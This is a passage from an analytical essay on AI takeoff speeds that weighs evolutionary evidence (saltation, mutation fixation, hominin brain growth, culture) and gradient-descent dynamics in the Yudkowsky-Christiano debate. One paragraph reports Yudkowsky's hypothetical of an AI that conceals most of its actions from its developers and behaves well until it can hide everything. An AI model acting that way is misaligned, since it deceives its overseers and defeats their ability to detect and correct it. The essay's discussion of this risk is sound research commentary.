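The first two premises are well supported, with Kimura's and Orr's qualifications. The accepted exceptions mostly reuse or combine abilities that had evolved earlier, as when one cell took in another that could already use oxygen. The third premise is plausible, and Hanson would agree with it. He thinks intelligence depends on many specialised tools and that a system's overall architecture matters less than researchers suppose. He told AI Impacts that he would reconsider if experiments showed that a better architecture could improve performance tenfold or a hundredfold.

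The fourth premise is doubtful because developers choose changes for a reason and can keep working for years on a design that performs badly, which a lineage of organisms can't do.

The sixth is false even in biology. In most of the successful Avida lineages, a single mutation produced the hardest operation, EQU, and one copying error let *E. coli* start growing on citrate. So AI's abilities could jump even if AI improves only through small changes in design.

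Someone could replace the sixth premise with Christiano's argument that abilities will grow smoothly because developers will profit from each intermediate system. But that argument would be just as strong if biologists had never considered saltation. Biology does show that a search without foresight can produce complex abilities through useful intermediates. This makes gradual progress in AI possible, but it doesn't show that developers will progress that way.

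### Choosing the comparison

In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky complained that *Takeoff speeds* treats smooth progress as the default and then gives a reason to set aside each exception. He listed nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the human species among the exceptions. He suspected that Christiano had based this default on competitive manufacturing industries, where many small improvements make a product 10 per cent better each year. Christiano had never argued that AI belongs with such industries.

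A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* thinks people do the same when discussing nuclear weapons, making the history look smooth by choosing a convenient measure and period.

This complaint is fair, but it applies to both sides. Forecasters can cite the bomb's power if they expect a jump, or its cost if they don't. The size of a jump also depends on how one extends the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that also fits the earlier data. Forecasters can choose their biological comparisons too, likening AI to the gradual evolution of the eye or to the sudden origin of a cordgrass.

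This objection applies less to AI Impacts' count than to a few favourite examples, because the count includes the many records where the researchers looked for a jump and found none. But we can't tell from the count whether AI will resemble the records with jumps or those without.

### Useless until the last part

Yudkowsky's other main objection was that a nearly finished technology may achieve almost nothing. About an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a slightly smaller pile of uranium and graphite that didn't. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. He also knew of no cryptocurrency that appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. A reader of Hanson's 2018 post made the same point about the atomic bomb. The many advances behind it produced no nuclear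 explosion at all until together they produced one equal to 22,000 tons of TNT.

The Avida experiments support both sides, because they show that a predecessor can be useful without being nearly as powerful as what comes next. A program that lacked just one of the necessary instructions could not do EQU at all, which is Yudkowsky's point. But most of those instructions were also used in simpler operations, so the earlier programs were useful in other ways, as Christiano would expect.

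Technology can probably advance further than life can without useful intermediates. Every ancestor of an eye had to belong to an animal that survived and reproduced, whereas the American government could fund work on the atomic bomb for years before it had one. AI differs somewhat from the bomb because companies can already sell weaker systems. People still disagree about whether those systems are slightly worse versions of a world-changing AI or a different kind of system that happens to be useful.

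Even a system nearly as capable might have little visible effect. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, which hardly matters if testing and approval take most of the time. He also imagined an AI that wants to act against its developers and can hide 95 per cent of what it does. It would have good reason to behave well until it could hide everything. The slightly weaker version would then exist, as Christiano predicts, without giving any warning.

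A threshold of this kind explains at least two of the jumps in AI Impacts' count. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. For the next 16 years, aeroplanes gained speed and range without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. The first to fly across without stopping was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

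The ballistic missile had to produce an even larger jump. It coasts for most of its flight, so it can't cross the Atlantic unless it reaches about 7,000 knots, and the record for crossing the Atlantic was then under 300. Grace thinks someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump, even though no one could have predicted it from the Atlantic record alone.

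## Second view: small evolutionary steps still made humans suddenly dominant

Yudkowsky's main example of a threshold comes from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees diverged roughly seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and still have similar bodies, brains and genes. Yet humans have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees live in a few African forests and fish for termites with sticks. If a small biological difference can have such a large effect, a modest improvement to an AI might too.

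This argument relies on gradualism. Evolution works through small changes and had little time to make them, so on Yudkowsky's view, fairly modest changes must have made people capable of science and technology. If the human brain had instead appeared in one enormous mutation, it would show only that a very different design can do very different things.

### The argument from chimpanzees

*Surprised by Brains*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 during his debate with Hanson, presents the idea as an imaginary conversation between two observers who have watched life evolve but have never seen an intelligent species. The Believer predicts that early humans will one day need only centuries to design complex machines. The Skeptic replies that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genome with humans, so they should be 95 per cent as good at exchanging ideas. The Believer suspects "discontinuous returns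 on brain complexity" but can't say what causes them. Perhaps learning compounds during childhood, or perhaps thinking has a critical threshold, so that one missing part makes a difference as large as that between walking and flying.

A reader complained that this was a surface analogy, and Yudkowsky agreed. He wanted to show how absurd an accurate forecast of human civilisation would once have sounded, not to prove that AI would follow the same course.

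In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) made a more careful case by asking whether brains became harder to improve as they got better. If they did, progress should have slowed. But the change from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained ape that walked upright, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the change from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took only about 1.8 million. He admits that these intervals depend on which fossils one chooses to name, but he thinks brain size, tools and signs of speech also show steady or slightly accelerating progress.

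He also argued that if each improvement had been much harder than the last, other species would have nearly caught up while human ancestors struggled with the next one. Many species are poisonous, for example, and none has poison so good that it has driven out the rest, but no other species has anything close to human language.

One possible objection is that selection for intelligence became much stronger in human ancestors. Brains might then have kept improving at a steady rate even though each improvement was harder to find. Yudkowsky's answer depends on how long a helpful mutation takes to spread.

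### How fast a helpful mutation spreads

Suppose a new mutation gives its carriers a fitness advantage s in a population of N individuals. Its chance of reaching fixation is about 2s, and if it succeeds, it takes about

2 ln(N) / s generations

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm appears because the number of carriers grows roughly exponentially at first. It takes about ln(N)/s generations for a single copy to become common, and about as long again for the last copies of the old version to disappear.

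In Yudkowsky's example, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage arises in a population of 500,000. It has about a 6 per cent chance of fixation, so on average it has to arise about 17 times before it becomes fixed. Spreading through the population then takes about 2 ln(500,000)/0.03, or 875, generations, which is about 22,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Population size has little effect on this time, since doubling it adds only 46 generations.

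This matters because some mutations are useful only in combination. If mutation B helps only animals that already have mutation A, selection can't do much with B until A is common. If mutation C needs both, it has to wait for both. The human lineage has had something like 250,000 generations since it separated from the chimpanzee lineage, which limits how many such mutations could have spread one after another:

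| Advantage of each mutation | Chance of fixation | Generations to spread | Number that fit in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 260 | 950 |
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 290 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,600 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26,000 | 10 |

Yudkowsky concludes that stronger selection could not have built a complex new organ in the time available. He thinks the anatomy fits this conclusion because a human brain looks much like an enlarged chimpanzee brain, with a bigger prefrontal cortex and many smaller adjustments.

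The table limits the length of a chain of dependent mutations, but not the total number of mutations. Mutations that don't depend on each other can spread at the same time, and a dependent mutation can start to spread before the one it depends on has finished. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single DNA letters, and roughly half of those changes happened on the human side. Most of them probably do nothing, but if even one in a thousand matters, human ancestors acquired more than 17,000 changes that had some effect. The biological difference between the two species may therefore include many changes, even if the chains of dependent mutations were short.

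The formulas also set a minimum on how useful each successful mutation was. If improvements to the brain had begun to bring almost no advantage, hardly any would have spread. But Yudkowsky concedes that if everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, a tiny difference in cleverness could produce a large difference in the number of children, so a large advantage in fitness doesn't require a large advantage in thinking. He also concedes that steady returns combined with stronger selection would explain the evidence as well as increasing returns would. His 2013 argument is therefore good evidence that brains did not become drastically harder to improve, but it doesn't establish that they crossed a threshold.

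He did draw a forecast from it. He expected each stage to be easier for engineers than it had been for evolution, partly because engineers can design things that evolution almost never produces, such as a freely turning wheel. If they needed 80 years to build an AI with the intelligence of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another 90 to match modern humans, since most of the evolution of human intelligence had already happened by then. He allowed one exception, which was that engineers might match *Homo erectus* on most tasks by completely different means, as chess programs beat people without thinking as they do. Going from there to modern human intelligence could then be hard. This exception matters a great deal for language models, because they learn from human writing and don't resemble an ape that lacks a few final parts.

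### What the fossils show about brain size

Early members of the human lineage had brains of around 350 millilitres, and the average had reached 1,499 millilitres by the late Stone Age, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023). Brain size therefore doubled a little over twice in seven million years.

*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils covering 3.2 million years. Brain size changed little until about 2 million years ago, grew for half a million years, levelled off for 800,000 years, and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. Even the shorter period of growth lasted about 20,000 generations.

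Brain size increased by about 13 standard deviations in total. Selection could have achieved this in about 1,300 generations if it raised the average by a hundredth of a standard deviation per generation, as in the earlier example of animals growing larger. Human ancestors had nearly a hundred times that many generations, so the increase gives no reason to suspect a large mutation.

*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) found that brains grew relative to body size mainly within species, and that they grew faster in more recent species. The study used 285 fossil skulls. It repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree, because the dates, body sizes and relationships of many fossils are uncertain. Gould and Eldredge had thought that each human species stayed much the same, and that brains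 grew on average because larger-brained species outlasted the others. But the number of times a lineage had branched did not predict its brain size, which goes against their theory of punctuated equilibrium in this case.

A separate analysis gives this result some support. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) cites it as attributing 64 to 88 per cent of the trend to growth within lineages. The figure depends on how many species researchers recognise, since splitting the same fossils into more species leaves less change within each.

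Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, are more sceptical of steady selection. They measured the shapes of 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls and found that stasis or a random walk explained the changes better than selection in one direction. But they had only five or six successive groups in each lineage, very few for telling such patterns apart. Stasis best fitted overall braincase size in the modern human lineage, even though the average rose across the first three groups and later fell. In the Neanderthal lineage, leaving out or merging some groups changed which model fitted best.

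None of these studies found a jump in brain size. They disagree about whether growth was steady or came in bursts, but even the bursts lasted hundreds of thousands of years. The abrupt change was in what people did with their brains. *Homo erectus* had a brain roughly two-thirds the size of a modern one, made stone tools and spread from Africa to Indonesia, but had far less than two-thirds of modern humans' effect on the planet. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a design close to the human one can produce results far short of human ones.

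But brain growth did not coincide with the fastest progress either. Brains have become slightly smaller since the last ice age, while people invented farming, writing and spaceflight. Neanderthals invented none of these, though their brains were about as large as ours. Fossil skulls show the size and outer shape of a brain but very little of its wiring, so we can't use them to rule out a small internal change with a large effect.

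### One mutation for language

The computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed a change of this kind in *Why Only Us* (2016). Theirs is the only prominent theory of the human mind that openly questions gradualism. They think human language rests on an operation called Merge, which joins two items into a unit that can itself be merged. It can join "old" and "houses", then join the result to "paint", and so on without limit. In their view, a mutation that slightly rewired one person's brain made Merge possible. Merge helped that person think, spread through a small population, and only later became useful for communication.

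They expect a single step mainly because Merge seems impossible to divide, since a mind either can combine units without limit or it can't. They also point out that signs of symbolic behaviour appear late in the archaeological record. They think that concepts and the ability to make and hear speech sounds existed before the mutation, so the mutation they propose is more like the duplication that let *E. coli* use citrate than like Goldschmidt's macromutations.

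Pedro Tiago Martins and Cedric Boeckx replied in *Language evolution and complexity considerations* (2019) that a simple description doesn't imply a simple origin. Merge describes mathematically what speakers can do, but the brain may need many mechanisms to do it, and these could have evolved separately for other uses. For example, EQU in the Avida experiments was all or nothing, yet most of its instructions also served simpler operations.

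Bart de Boer, Bill Thompson and colleagues tested the theory mathematically in *Evolutionary dynamics do not motivate a single-mutant theory of human language* (2020). They considered a population with an effective size of no more than about 15,000. Effective size measures how strongly chance affects which genes survive, and is usually smaller than a headcount. They used diffusion analysis, which describes how selection and chance change a variant's frequency, to calculate how likely mutations with different advantages are to spread. They combined this with extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to estimate how often such mutations arise.

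A mutation with a huge advantage is much more likely to spread if it occurs, but it is also much less likely to occur. A simplified calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the sizes of helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution, their chance of spreading is proportional to their size, and language requires a total gain of ten times the average mutation. If each route uses mutations of equal size, the expected waits compare as follows:

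| Route to the same total gain | Expected wait (fastest route = 1) |
|---|---|
| One mutation, ten times the average | 119 |
| Five mutations, each twice the average | 1 |
| Ten mutations of average size | 1.5 |
| One hundred mutations, each a tenth of the average | 60 |

De Boer and colleagues reached the same general conclusion, that a medium number of medium-sized mutations is the most likely route. This resembles Kimura's correction to Fisher, which favoured mutations of intermediate size.

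Their model can't rule out a single mutation, since unlikely events sometimes happen, and it depends on assumptions about mutations that nobody has identified. Boeckx also co-wrote both replies, so they are not fully independent. But they do undermine Berwick and Chomsky's main reason for expecting a single step. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require a single step, because five medium-sized mutations could have given people language quickly enough for it to hold.

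### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano accepts that humans became powerful very quickly, but thinks this is weak evidence about AI because evolution was not selecting for technological ability. A chimpanzee succeeds by finding food, avoiding danger and dealing with other chimpanzees, and gains almost nothing from a slightly better aptitude for science. There could therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology, but that selection did not favor for millions of years because they brought no immediate benefit.

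Christiano adds that human intelligence is most valuable to groups, but selection acts mainly on individuals. Someone who teaches a useful skill to the next generation may benefit the whole group without having more children. When circumstances changed and these abilities began to help individuals reproduce, selection could improve them quickly. Technological progress would then look sudden, even if fitness had risen smoothly.

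AI developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful at every stage. If a simple change made an AI much better at research, they would probably adopt it as soon as they could, even in a system that was still weak in other ways. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to grow more smoothly in AI than it did in apes. His argument only requires developers to keep the improvements that make AI more useful, not to be much better than evolution at finding them.

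The blog post *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* responds that evolution's small steps make the human case stronger evidence for sudden takeoff. If a process that can only take small steps produced a rapid gain in ability, then some small changes to a mind must produce large gains. AI developers might find the same changes, perhaps sooner if they are looking for them. A commenter disagreed, arguing that evolution may have gone a long time without selecting for general intelligence, then made ordinary progress once it did. Both accounts fit what happened, and choosing between them would require knowing how well apes would have done if selection had favoured technology from the start.

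### Whether developers could miss something too

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo tried to work out which account is more likely by asking why other animals have so little culture, the ability to learn from others and build on what they knew. He gave a 45 per cent chance that the main reason is that selection did not directly favour cultural skills, as Christiano's argument requires. He gave a 40 per cent chance that these skills are not much use to animals without nearly human abilities in other respects, and a 15 per cent chance that they are too complex for such animals to evolve. He calls these estimates very rough.

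The last two possibilities would make a jump in AI more likely, because the ability would take off once other abilities were in place, whatever developers were aiming for. Ngo illustrates this with the accuracy of copying. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about 10 people on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 per cent it passes through about 20, and by the same formula, at 99 per cent it would pass through 100. A small gain in accuracy can therefore make knowledge last much longer. But some skills are much easier to copy than others, so learners may become able to copy them one at a time as they improve, which would make the overall change smoother.

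Ngo also doubts that selection could have ignored culture so completely. Some animals evolved altruism even though it puts the individual at a disadvantage, probably by helping relatives first. Language might have started within families in the same way. If a little culture would have been very useful to chimpanzees, it is odd that they have so little.

He then questions the other half of Christiano's argument, because developers who want useful AI may still overlook a simple way to get it. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* described the limits of simple neural networks, and much of the field then dismissed an approach that later proved extremely powerful. Ngo puts only a 30 per cent chance on developers continually pursuing every simple but powerful change. A long delay could also make the eventual jump larger. If a new idea works better with more computing power,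 it will have a greater effect when discovered after computers have become a thousand times faster.

Developers also can't always train for exactly what they want. They train language models largely to predict text, which is easy to measure, and hope that useful abilities will follow. An ability that nobody measures could then change abruptly, as technology did while evolution was selecting for something else. Christiano accepts that this happens within individual training runs but doubts that it happens across the whole field. Many companies compete to find uses for AI, which supports his view. Companies can also use an AI long before it is complete because, as Ngo notes, people can fill the gaps in its abilities, whereas an animal has to do everything well enough to survive.

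Ngo found Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing, and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### Culture as a one-time release

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares used the phrase "sharp left turn" for a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas, but the training meant to keep its behaviour acceptable does not carry over to them. Soares and others have used human evolution to argue that this is plausible. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues that the comparison fails because humans' sudden rise had a cause that is absent from AI training.

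An animal learns throughout its life, but most of what it learns is lost when it dies. Only genes reliably pass to the next generation, and they change very slowly. Once people could teach their children, each generation could start from what the previous one knew. Pope estimates the effect by supposing that a brain updates twice a second. That is about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, compared with one round of natural selection. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survives as culture, culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do.

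These figures are very rough, and an update to a brain is not really comparable to a generation of selection. But even if culture kept only one part in ten million, it would still be about a hundred times faster than selection. Pope concludes that individual brains could have improved smoothly while human achievements took off, because culture began to preserve learning, nearly all of which had previously been lost. This fits the fossil record well, since the fastest progress came after brains had stopped growing.

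AI training has no comparable waste to remove. Developers put most of their computing power into training a single large model, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and making one small change to the design. Some researchers have tried methods that run fast learning inside a slower search. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computing for the inner learning as for the outer search, far below a ratio of a billion. Later researchers achieved about the same performance with almost none of the inner learning.

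Developers train most new models from scratch, but each new model also uses far more computing than the last. If each takes four times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together took only a third as much as the latest. Recovering that earlier computing would help a little, but it would not make progress thousands of times faster. Language models also learn from accumulated human culture, which chimpanzees never had.

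Critics can accept this account of culture and still object that it doesn't explain what made culture possible. Chimpanzees also lose what they have learned when they die, but they never overcame this as people did. Some biological change gave people language and a talent for imitation. If that change was modest, Yudkowsky is still right that a small difference in design opened up a much faster way of improving. Pope explains why the effect was so large, and his explanation makes an identical leap in AI unlikely, but he can't rule out that AI has some other obstacle whose removal would have a large effect.

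Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, suggests one in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He emphasises that humanity learned autonomously, with no library of science to imitate. Early humans came up with ideas, judged which ones made sense, and built on the good ones. A model that has learned mainly by imitating human writing may not be able to do this for long without help, so AI could change considerably once models can. A related obstacle is that a model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, so much of what it works out during a task is lost unless someone saves it or uses it for further training.

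Pope thinks AI could still cause a fast takeoff by contributing to AI research or by gathering its own training data. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap, and easier to study in advance because developers can already experiment with early versions. So he and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about whether evolution is evidence for a sudden change, and less about whether one is possible.

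A commenter on *Surprised by Brains* pointed out that useful genes hardly ever pass between species, so chimpanzees could not acquire human ancestors' improvements. Ideas pass between human societies much more easily, which limits how far ahead the inventors can get. If AI developers copy each other's methods, one project is less likely to leave the rest behind as humans left chimpanzees. Yudkowsky replies that AI designs might be so different that an improvement to one is useless to another. Either way, copying affects the gap between developers more than the speed at which the leading AI improves.

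### A planet with observers

Everyone who asks how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are. Its appearance on Earth is therefore weak evidence of how hard it was to evolve. This is an anthropic effect, in which the conditions needed for someone to make an observation influence what they observe.

Yudkowsky considers whether this could have made the step from apes to humans look easier than it was. He imagines people trying to pick five locks in five hours, when some of the locks take 10 hours on average and others take 100. Almost everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the harder locks take no longer on average than the easier ones, because anyone who spent a typical amount of time on a hard lock would have run out of time. If a step has a tiny, constant chance of happening in each hour, and it did happen within the time limit, it was about equally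 likely to have happened in any of those hours.

The same should hold for evolution. If intelligence required several extremely unlikely steps, then on a planet where all of them happened, they would usually be spread fairly evenly over its history. If five such steps were scattered at random over Earth's 4.5 billion years, the chance that a given gap between consecutive steps would be seven million years or less is under 1 per cent. Yudkowsky concludes that an extremely unlikely step could lie somewhere before the first mammals, but probably not between apes and humans.

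This is a reasonable defence, but it applies only to steps that were extremely unlikely. It also doesn't support the single-mutation theory of language. Observers must descend from a lineage that acquired language, but that lineage is still more likely to have acquired it by a likelier route.

The absence of rivals is harder to interpret. Yudkowsky took it as evidence that improvements to the brain did not become much harder to find, but the first species to build a civilisation would almost always find itself alone anyway, because civilisation spreads much faster than species evolve. Farming and cities took about 10,000 years to cover much of the world, so a lineage only half a million years behind would still have been living in small bands when people arrived. The gap between humans and chimpanzees also looks wider because the species in between have died out. Neanderthals used fire, made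 complex tools and had brains as large as ours, and they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans settling across Europe.

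## Third view: designers and training algorithms can take larger steps

Some writers doubt that biologists' reasons for gradualism apply to AI at all. Mutations arise without regard to what would help, and natural selection can keep a design only if the organism survives and reproduces. Engineers can plan several changes together and build a machine that has no working predecessors. Yudkowsky holds this view alongside his argument from chimpanzees that small changes can have enormous effects.

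### The freely rotating wheel

Yudkowsky's main example is a wheel that turns freely on its axle. Evolution has produced one only a handful of times. The best known is ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes most of a cell's usable energy and has a part that spins like a rotor. Wheels are very efficient, so Yudkowsky attributes their rarity to the lack of useful intermediate stages, especially for an organ that has to grow from tissue. A wheel can't turn freely until it is completely detached from its axle, and a wheel of living tissue would still need a blood supply. Engineers "can hold whole designs in their imagination" and correct faults before they build anything, so they can reach a good wheel without first making a series of bad ones.

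The example is weaker than it looks, because animals may lack wheels simply because wheels are not much use on rough ground. But the general point is sound, since someone who can imagine a distant design may be able to go straight to it from a local peak.

Yudkowsky expects engineers to find each stage easier than evolution did, partly because natural selection is so slow. He imagines that every 2 per cent improvement to car engines since the Model T had needed a thousand generations to spread, and had only a 4 per cent chance of spreading at all. He notes that engineers had not yet built a machine that fully reproduces itself, which may be a counterexample. Even if engineers have an easier task than evolution did, they may not take larger steps. Car engines have improved much faster than any organ, but a good deal of that improvement came from small refinements.

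### Who designs a learning algorithm?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) objects to the common comparison of gradient descent to evolution and the trained network to the human brain. If that comparison were right, developers would find an intelligent system through an enormous automated search, without knowing how the system worked. Byrnes expects them to do most of the design themselves. People who wanted to build flying machines studied birds and worked out some aerodynamics, then built and tested machines, rather than breeding thousands of generations of machines and keeping the best fliers.

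He prefers to compare the genome with the code that engineers write. In this comparison, engineers play the role of evolution, an animal's learning during its lifetime corresponds to training, and its adult behaviour corresponds to the trained network's behaviour. This fits Pope's argument, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, that humans' sudden rise had causes specific to evolution.

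Byrnes has a good explanation of why people would leave some design work to an automated search and do the rest themselves. A search suits programs that are quick to run but too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A computer can run an image classifier thousands of times a second, so a search can make a vast number of small corrections. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles, but testing one may take weeks on a supercomputer. With weeks between results, a search would produce far too little information to design a new algorithm from scratch. Programmers would do better to look at each result, work out what went wrong and change the code to fix it.

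Byrnes acknowledged that the language model GPT-3 was an awkward case for his argument. It can, in a loose sense, learn from the text a user gives it, and gradient descent found that ability without anyone designing it. He didn't think this kind of learning would be enough for AGI. Language models have become far more capable since he wrote, and much of what they can do depends on internal mechanisms that nobody designed, so this exception is now harder to set aside. His argument describes how people invent training methods better than it describes how a trained network gets its abilities.

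### Two searches, one inside the other

AI development therefore contains two searches, which differ in almost every respect that mattered in the case against saltation:

| | Engineers changing the method | Gradient descent changing the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The architecture, the training data or the training procedure | Up to billions of numbers inside one network |
| What guides the change | Theory, earlier experiments and guesswork | The calculated slope of the error |
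| Size of one change | Anything from one setting to a completely new design | Very small |
| Number of attempts | Few at full scale | Many thousands in each training run |
| Can people follow the result? | Mostly | Hardly at all |

When engineers replace one architecture with another, they usually train the new network from scratch, so all its parameters adjust to the new design. Embryos also adjust to changes, as when blood vessels and nerves grow to fit an extra toe, but retraining adjusts much more of the system. A large change is therefore much less likely to produce parts that don't work together in a network than in an organism.

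A trained network is more like an organism. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, points out that engineers can take most machines apart and modify one component, whereas a trained network's knowledge lies in a mass of interacting parameters that people can't separate or understand. If developers train a network on one task and then only on a second, it usually loses much of its skill at the first. It can learn both if they train it on both together, so it has enough room for the two skills. Erden compares training's slow tuning of many small parameters with the modern synthesis's picture of evolution, and thinks AI researchers should learn from later research on how organisms develop.

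Erden's claim that present methods are "completely incapable" of adding new knowledge to old is too strong, because developers can mix earlier examples into later training. But they need to do this because a parameter that helps with a new task may already be used for something else, and changing it can disrupt that use. Many mutations have harmful side effects for much the same reason.

### How far a well-aimed step can go

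Fisher's odds against large mutations don't apply to a step aimed straight at the optimum. If the optimum is a distance d away, such a step helps at any length below 2d, however many traits there are. A step of exactly d lands on the optimum, and one between d and 2d overshoots but still ends closer than it started.

Engineers seldom know the exact direction, but even a rough idea is worth a great deal. A step at an angle θ to the straight line helps at any length below 2d cos θ. The best length is d cos θ, which leaves the design at a distance of d sin θ:

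| Angle from the straight line | Longest step that helps | Best length | Distance left after the best step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2d | d | 0 |
| 45° | 1.41d | 0.71d | 0.71d |
| 60° | d | 0.5d | 0.87d |
| 80° | 0.35d | 0.17d | 0.98d |
| 89° | 0.03d | 0.02d | 0.9998d |

With 100 traits, a typical random mutation in the forward direction is about 84 degrees off the line, so it helps only if it is shorter than 0.2d. With a million traits it is about 89.9 degrees off, and the limit falls to 0.002d. Even an engineer who aims poorly, 60 degrees off, can take a helpful step of nearly d in either case.

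This is a strong reply to Fisher's argument, as long as the engineer knows something about the direction of the optimum. An engineer with a mistaken theory may make changes that are no better than random mutations. The calculation also assumes that performance depends only on the distance to a single optimum. On a more complicated landscape, a direction that looks right at the start can be wrong a little further on.

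### Why gradient descent still takes short steps

Unlike mutation, which is random with respect to fitness, gradient descent calculates which direction to change a network's weights to reduce its error. But it measures the slope of the error only at the current weights. How far it can safely change them in one step depends on curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes along the way.

Suppose the error depends on one parameter and forms a bowl with curvature a. At a distance x from the bottom, the slope is ax. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small number called the learning rate, η, and moves the parameter downhill by the result:

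new x = x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

If ηa equals 1, the step lands at the bottom. If it is between 1 and 2, the step overshoots but still ends closer to the bottom. If it is more than 2, the parameter ends up higher on the opposite side, where the slope is steeper, so the next step overshoots by even more. The learning rate therefore has to stay below 2/a. With one parameter, this is the same limit as in Fisher's model, because a step can then cover at most twice the distance to the bottom.

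In the simplest form of gradient descent, all of a network's parameters share one learning rate, so the direction with the sharpest curvature limits the rate for every direction. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a bowl that has a curvature of 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. The limit on the learning rate is 2/20, or 0.1. At a rate of 0.09, ten steps bring the network to 11 per cent of its original distance from the bottom in the sharp direction and 39 per cent in the gentle one. After ten steps at 0.11, it is closer in the gentle direction but about six times farther away in the sharp one. The slope is also an imperfect guide to where the bottom lies. If the network starts equally far from the bottom in both directions, the steepest way down is 42 degrees off the straight line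 to the bottom.

Real error surfaces are less regular, so Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpest curvature as they trained a range of networks. It tended to rise to about 2/η and stay there. In one run the network began to swing back and forth across the sharpest direction, and its error jumped. The swings stopped growing, which they would not have done in a simple bowl, and the error soon began to fall again, though unevenly. In another run, the researchers cut the learning rate by a third, and the curvature rose to the new limit. Very small steps avoided the limit altogether, but in one comparison training then took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

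These experiments used the whole training set for every step, whereas developers normally use a small batch of examples. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the same behaviour under more realistic conditions. They trained language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters in more than 100 runs, and examined over 3,000 saved versions. Around each one, they replaced the real error surface with a simpler approximation and simulated training on it with longer and shorter steps. The learning rate in use was often close to the limit at which the simulation broke down, and in one example raising it by a fifth was enough to cause the breakdown. Training moved away from the limit when the batches were small or the learning rate fell far enough late in the run. Models trained at about ten times the estimated limit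 finished with a higher error.

Researchers are still working out how general this pattern is. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies Muon, a newer training method that more and more developers use for language models. A suitably redefined measure of curvature still levelled off, but other parts of the earlier account no longer held. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that curvature rises only if it starts below the level at which training would hold it.

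Gradient descent doesn't move at random, so it violates the first premise of the case against saltation. It still improves a network through a long series of small changes, because the slope it calculates gives a far better direction than a mutation has but is reliable only near the network's current weights. The argument that AI can take large steps in design therefore has to rely mainly on the engineers.

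### When random changes help

Large language models complicate the comparison further, because random changes can sometimes improve them too, once they have been trained. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) added small random numbers to all the parameters of language models ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The larger the model, the more often such a change improved its performance on a given task. Another experiment generated 5,000 random variants of a 7-billion-parameter model, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by voting. Across models of up to 8 billion parameters, this crude approach mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training that used the same amount of computing.

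Fisher's model may allow for this because its n is the number of traits that matter, and a single task may depend on far fewer directions than a network has parameters. If all of a network's billions of parameters mattered independently, a random change should be almost entirely sideways. A general-purpose model may also be far from the best version of itself for one narrow task. Gan and Isola's simplest experiment fits this explanation. They trained small networks to continue curves, then tested random variants on a straight line. Variants of an untrained network were useless. When the network had learned many kinds of curve, some variants did better on the line than the original. A network trained only on straight lines was already so good that random changes did not improve it.

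The random changes that helped most with one task tended to make the model worse at others, as Fisher would expect if many abilities share the same parameters. Some of the gains came from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models with a set of school mathematics problems. It tried 300 random changes to each model, kept the 20 that scored best, and tested those on new questions. At least one of the 20 still helped in 12 of the models, but on average only a fifth of the chosen changes did.

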